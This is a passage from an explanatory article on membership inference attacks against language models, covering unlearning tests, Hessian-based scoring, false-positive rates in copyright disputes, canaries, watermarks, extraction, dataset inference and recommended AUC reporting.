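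An unlearning test also requires that the attack can detect the text before unlearning. Raw loss may barely reveal a text that a large model saw once in pretraining, so an unlearning method that did nothing would pass. Developers can also rarely afford to retrain such a model for comparison. In practice, they have to test the method on smaller models and hope that it works as well on the large one.

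Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *MoPe*, question whether the loss is good evidence of unlearning in the first place. They added small random changes to all the parameters of a model and measured how much the loss on a text rose, averaging over up to 20 altered copies of the model. If the changes have a standard deviation of σ, the average rise is approximately

(σ² / 2) × the trace of the Hessian

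The trace of the Hessian sums the loss's curvature along each parameter. Training moves the parameters towards a low point of the loss on the training texts, so Li and colleagues expected the loss to rise more sharply around that point for members than for non-members. On Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, this score had a higher AUC than the raw loss and identified some members whose loss was average.

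A developer could therefore bring the loss on a deleted text back to normal while leaving other traces of it in the parameters. But some of Li and colleagues' improvement may come from differences between the deduplicated Pile, which supplied their members, and its test set. An unlearning test should still include attacks other than the one the method was designed to defeat, as well as attempts to extract the text or get the model to paraphrase it.

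Unlearning can have side effects that none of these tests detect. RC Trust's *When language models remember too much* summarizes a 2026 talk in which the computer scientist Ivan Habernal warned that unlearning may change a model's behaviour elsewhere, including its safety.

### Why outsiders can't establish the false-positive rate

A novelist who uses a membership inference attack to accuse a developer of training on her book has to convince a judge that the attack would probably not have flagged the book if the model had not been trained on it. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that she can't do this with an ordinary attack.

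A novelist's accusation that a developer trained a model on her book can be treated as a hypothesis test. Under the null hypothesis, the developer trained the model on the same data but without the book. The false-positive rate is the probability that a model trained this way would still have a loss on the book below the threshold. To measure it, the novelist would have to train such models, which would require the rest of the training data, the training procedure and a great deal of money.

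Researchers usually estimate the false-positive rate from other texts that the model has not seen, but the rate for the book may be different. In an extreme example from Zhang and colleagues, models not trained on the book have a loss of 0 on it half the time and 1 otherwise, while their loss on every other unseen text is 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the estimate from the other texts is zero, but the true rate for the book is 50%.

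Real models are probably less erratic, as the similar losses of the two official OLMo 2 runs suggest. Differences between the book and the comparison texts are a bigger problem, and they cause the same errors here as in research benchmarks. A novelist could compare her book with novels published just after the model's training data ends, but only if her book came out just before. Even then, the developer may have collected novels years earlier than other data, in which case her book was never in the training data. The developer may also have added some texts after the official cutoff.

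A false accusation is more likely when the training data contains texts similar to the disputed one. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often flag non-members that closely resemble a member. They imagine an auditor presenting an attack's result to a jury, and the accused company responding with a list of these false positives. In their view, the attacks can show that a model memorized a group of similar records, but not which of them it was trained on.

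A judge may not need the very low false-positive rates that scientists like, but without any reliable rate it is impossible to say how much the evidence is worth. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the test = odds before the test × (true-positive rate / false-positive rate)

If an attack flags 3.8% of members and 1% of non-members, a flag multiplies the odds of membership by 3.8. But if it flags 3.8% of members and 4% of non-members for the kind of book in question, a flag slightly lowers those odds. The AUC alone does not give these rates.

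Zhang and colleagues' argument concerns models whose training data is secret. It does not apply when researchers control the training, or to models such as OLMo 2, whose training data is public. If a court orders a developer to hand over its training data, searching that data for the disputed book is better than any attack.

### Random markers, watermarks and extraction

An author can avoid the problem by adding something random to a text before publishing it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a news publisher could attach a random nine-digit identifier to each article, or hide a random string in the web page where only automated crawlers are likely to read it. Researchers call such a string a canary. To test a model, the publisher ranks the true string by its loss among other strings it could have drawn, as for the exposure score. If the publisher accuses the developer only when the true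 string is among the lowest k of N candidates, then

false-positive rate ≤ k / N

If the model did not train on the string, and the string did not influence anything else in the training data, the model's ranking is independent of the publisher's draw. The true string is then equally likely to have any rank, so with 10,000 candidates it has at most a 1% chance of ranking among the lowest 100. This holds even if the model ranks some strings unusually low, because the publisher was no more likely to draw those than any others.

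An exposure of b bits corresponds to a false-positive rate of 2^(−b), so a publisher needs about 6.6 bits for a rate of 1%.

The publisher can also combine weak results from many articles. Suppose it adds an independent random string to each of 100 articles and compares the model's loss on each string with its loss on one random alternative. If the model did not train on the articles, the added string should have the lower loss about 50 times, and the probability of this happening 65 times or more is only about 0.2%.

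The method can't help with texts already in circulation. Developers may also filter out strange strings, and even ten repetitions may have little effect on the loss, as with CroissantLLM. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that the developer did not use the articles. A successful test shows that the model trained on the string, although the string could have come from someone else's copy of the page.

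Watermarks spread a random signal through the whole text. A secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the program that writes or rewrites the text slightly favours green ones. A model trained on enough of this text will favour them too. Zhang and colleagues report that researchers could detect this preference when as little as 5% of the training text had a watermark. But 5% of a 4-trillion-token training set is 200 billion tokens, so this result is more relevant to fine-tuning than to a single publisher's articles in pretraining. Watermarking also lets a program influence the wording, which few novelists would want.

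Extraction needs no preparation. If a model completes a long, unusual passage word for word from a short prompt, chance is an unlikely explanation. Zhang and colleagues approximate the false-positive rate as the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations, assuming that all continuations are about equally likely. Completing "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" is a poor test because the prompt has few plausible continuations, while a news story could continue in countless ways. The estimated rate also rises with the number of prompts, so searching through a huge number of them can produce false positives. Cooper and colleagues' comparison with unseen passages is safer than assuming equally likely continuations.

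A model's ability to discuss a book is much weaker evidence that the book was in its training data. Zhang and colleagues mention authors who sued OpenAI partly because ChatGPT could summarize their books, but a model could learn to do that from reviews and Wikipedia pages.

### Dataset inference

Dataset inference, which Maini and colleagues applied to language models in 2024, tests whether a developer trained on a whole collection rather than a single text. The owner compares how well the model predicts the published texts with how well it predicts similar ones that no outsider could have used, then combines the differences. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a newspaper compares its articles with their unpublished earlier drafts. If the model predicts the published versions much better, the newspaper concludes that the developer trained on them.

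Combining texts makes the test very sensitive, as the 13 matched pairs in the OLMo 2 experiment showed. But that experiment assigned documents at random, whereas a newspaper prints the edited draft. Editors correct mistakes and smooth out awkward sentences, which makes the printed version easier for any model to predict. Suppose editing lowers the loss by an average of 0.02 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats between articles. With 100 articles, the average difference would be four standard errors from zero, which would look like overwhelming evidence of training on the articles even if the developer had never used them.

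Zhang and colleagues raise a second objection that would apply even if the choice were random. They imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne", and that a developer then removes every excerpt of the books from its training data. The model will still predict the text with "Harry Potter" more easily than the text with "Leo Osborne", because its training data includes many reviews, news stories and fan pages about Harry Potter. Those pages exist because the books were published, and the comparison can't separate their effect from the effect of training on the books themselves.

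This objection is strongest for famous works. Few people quote a routine company report, so publishing it changes little else in the training data. The objection also matters less for benchmark contamination. If people post the answers to test questions online and a model trains on those posts, its score is misleading even if the original test was not in its training data. Benchmark creators could publish a random half of their questions and keep the rest private. A lower loss on the published half would be evidence of contamination, direct or indirect.

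For copyright claims, Habernal seems right to conclude in the RC Trust summary that membership inference can provide evidence that a book was in the training data, but not definitive proof, especially when researchers know little about that data.

### What a report of an AUC should state

Banaei and colleagues recommend separating claims about single documents from claims about collections, since an attack that fails on the first can succeed on the second. For single documents, they report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate and the precision for a stated share of members, as well as the AUC. A reader also needs to know:

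- which model and checkpoint the researchers tested, and how often it trained on the members, if they know
- where the members and non-members came from, who or what decided which texts were members, and how well a blind baseline separated them
- how they scored the texts, including the tokens, context windows and any reference model, and whether a high or low score indicates membership
- how many independent texts they used, with a confidence interval for the AUC
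- which stronger attacks they tried, and what access and computation an attacker would need for them
- for personal data, the results for the most exposed people and groups as well as the average

For example, a developer might report: "We held out 5,000 texts at random before training and compared them with 5,000 texts that the model trained on once. The AUC of the raw loss was 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 0.53), and that of a blind baseline was 0.50. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack flagged 1.4% of members. If 1% of candidates were members, about 1.4% of the flagged texts would be members. Subtracting the loss of an earlier checkpoint raised the AUC to 0.60. We did not test extraction."
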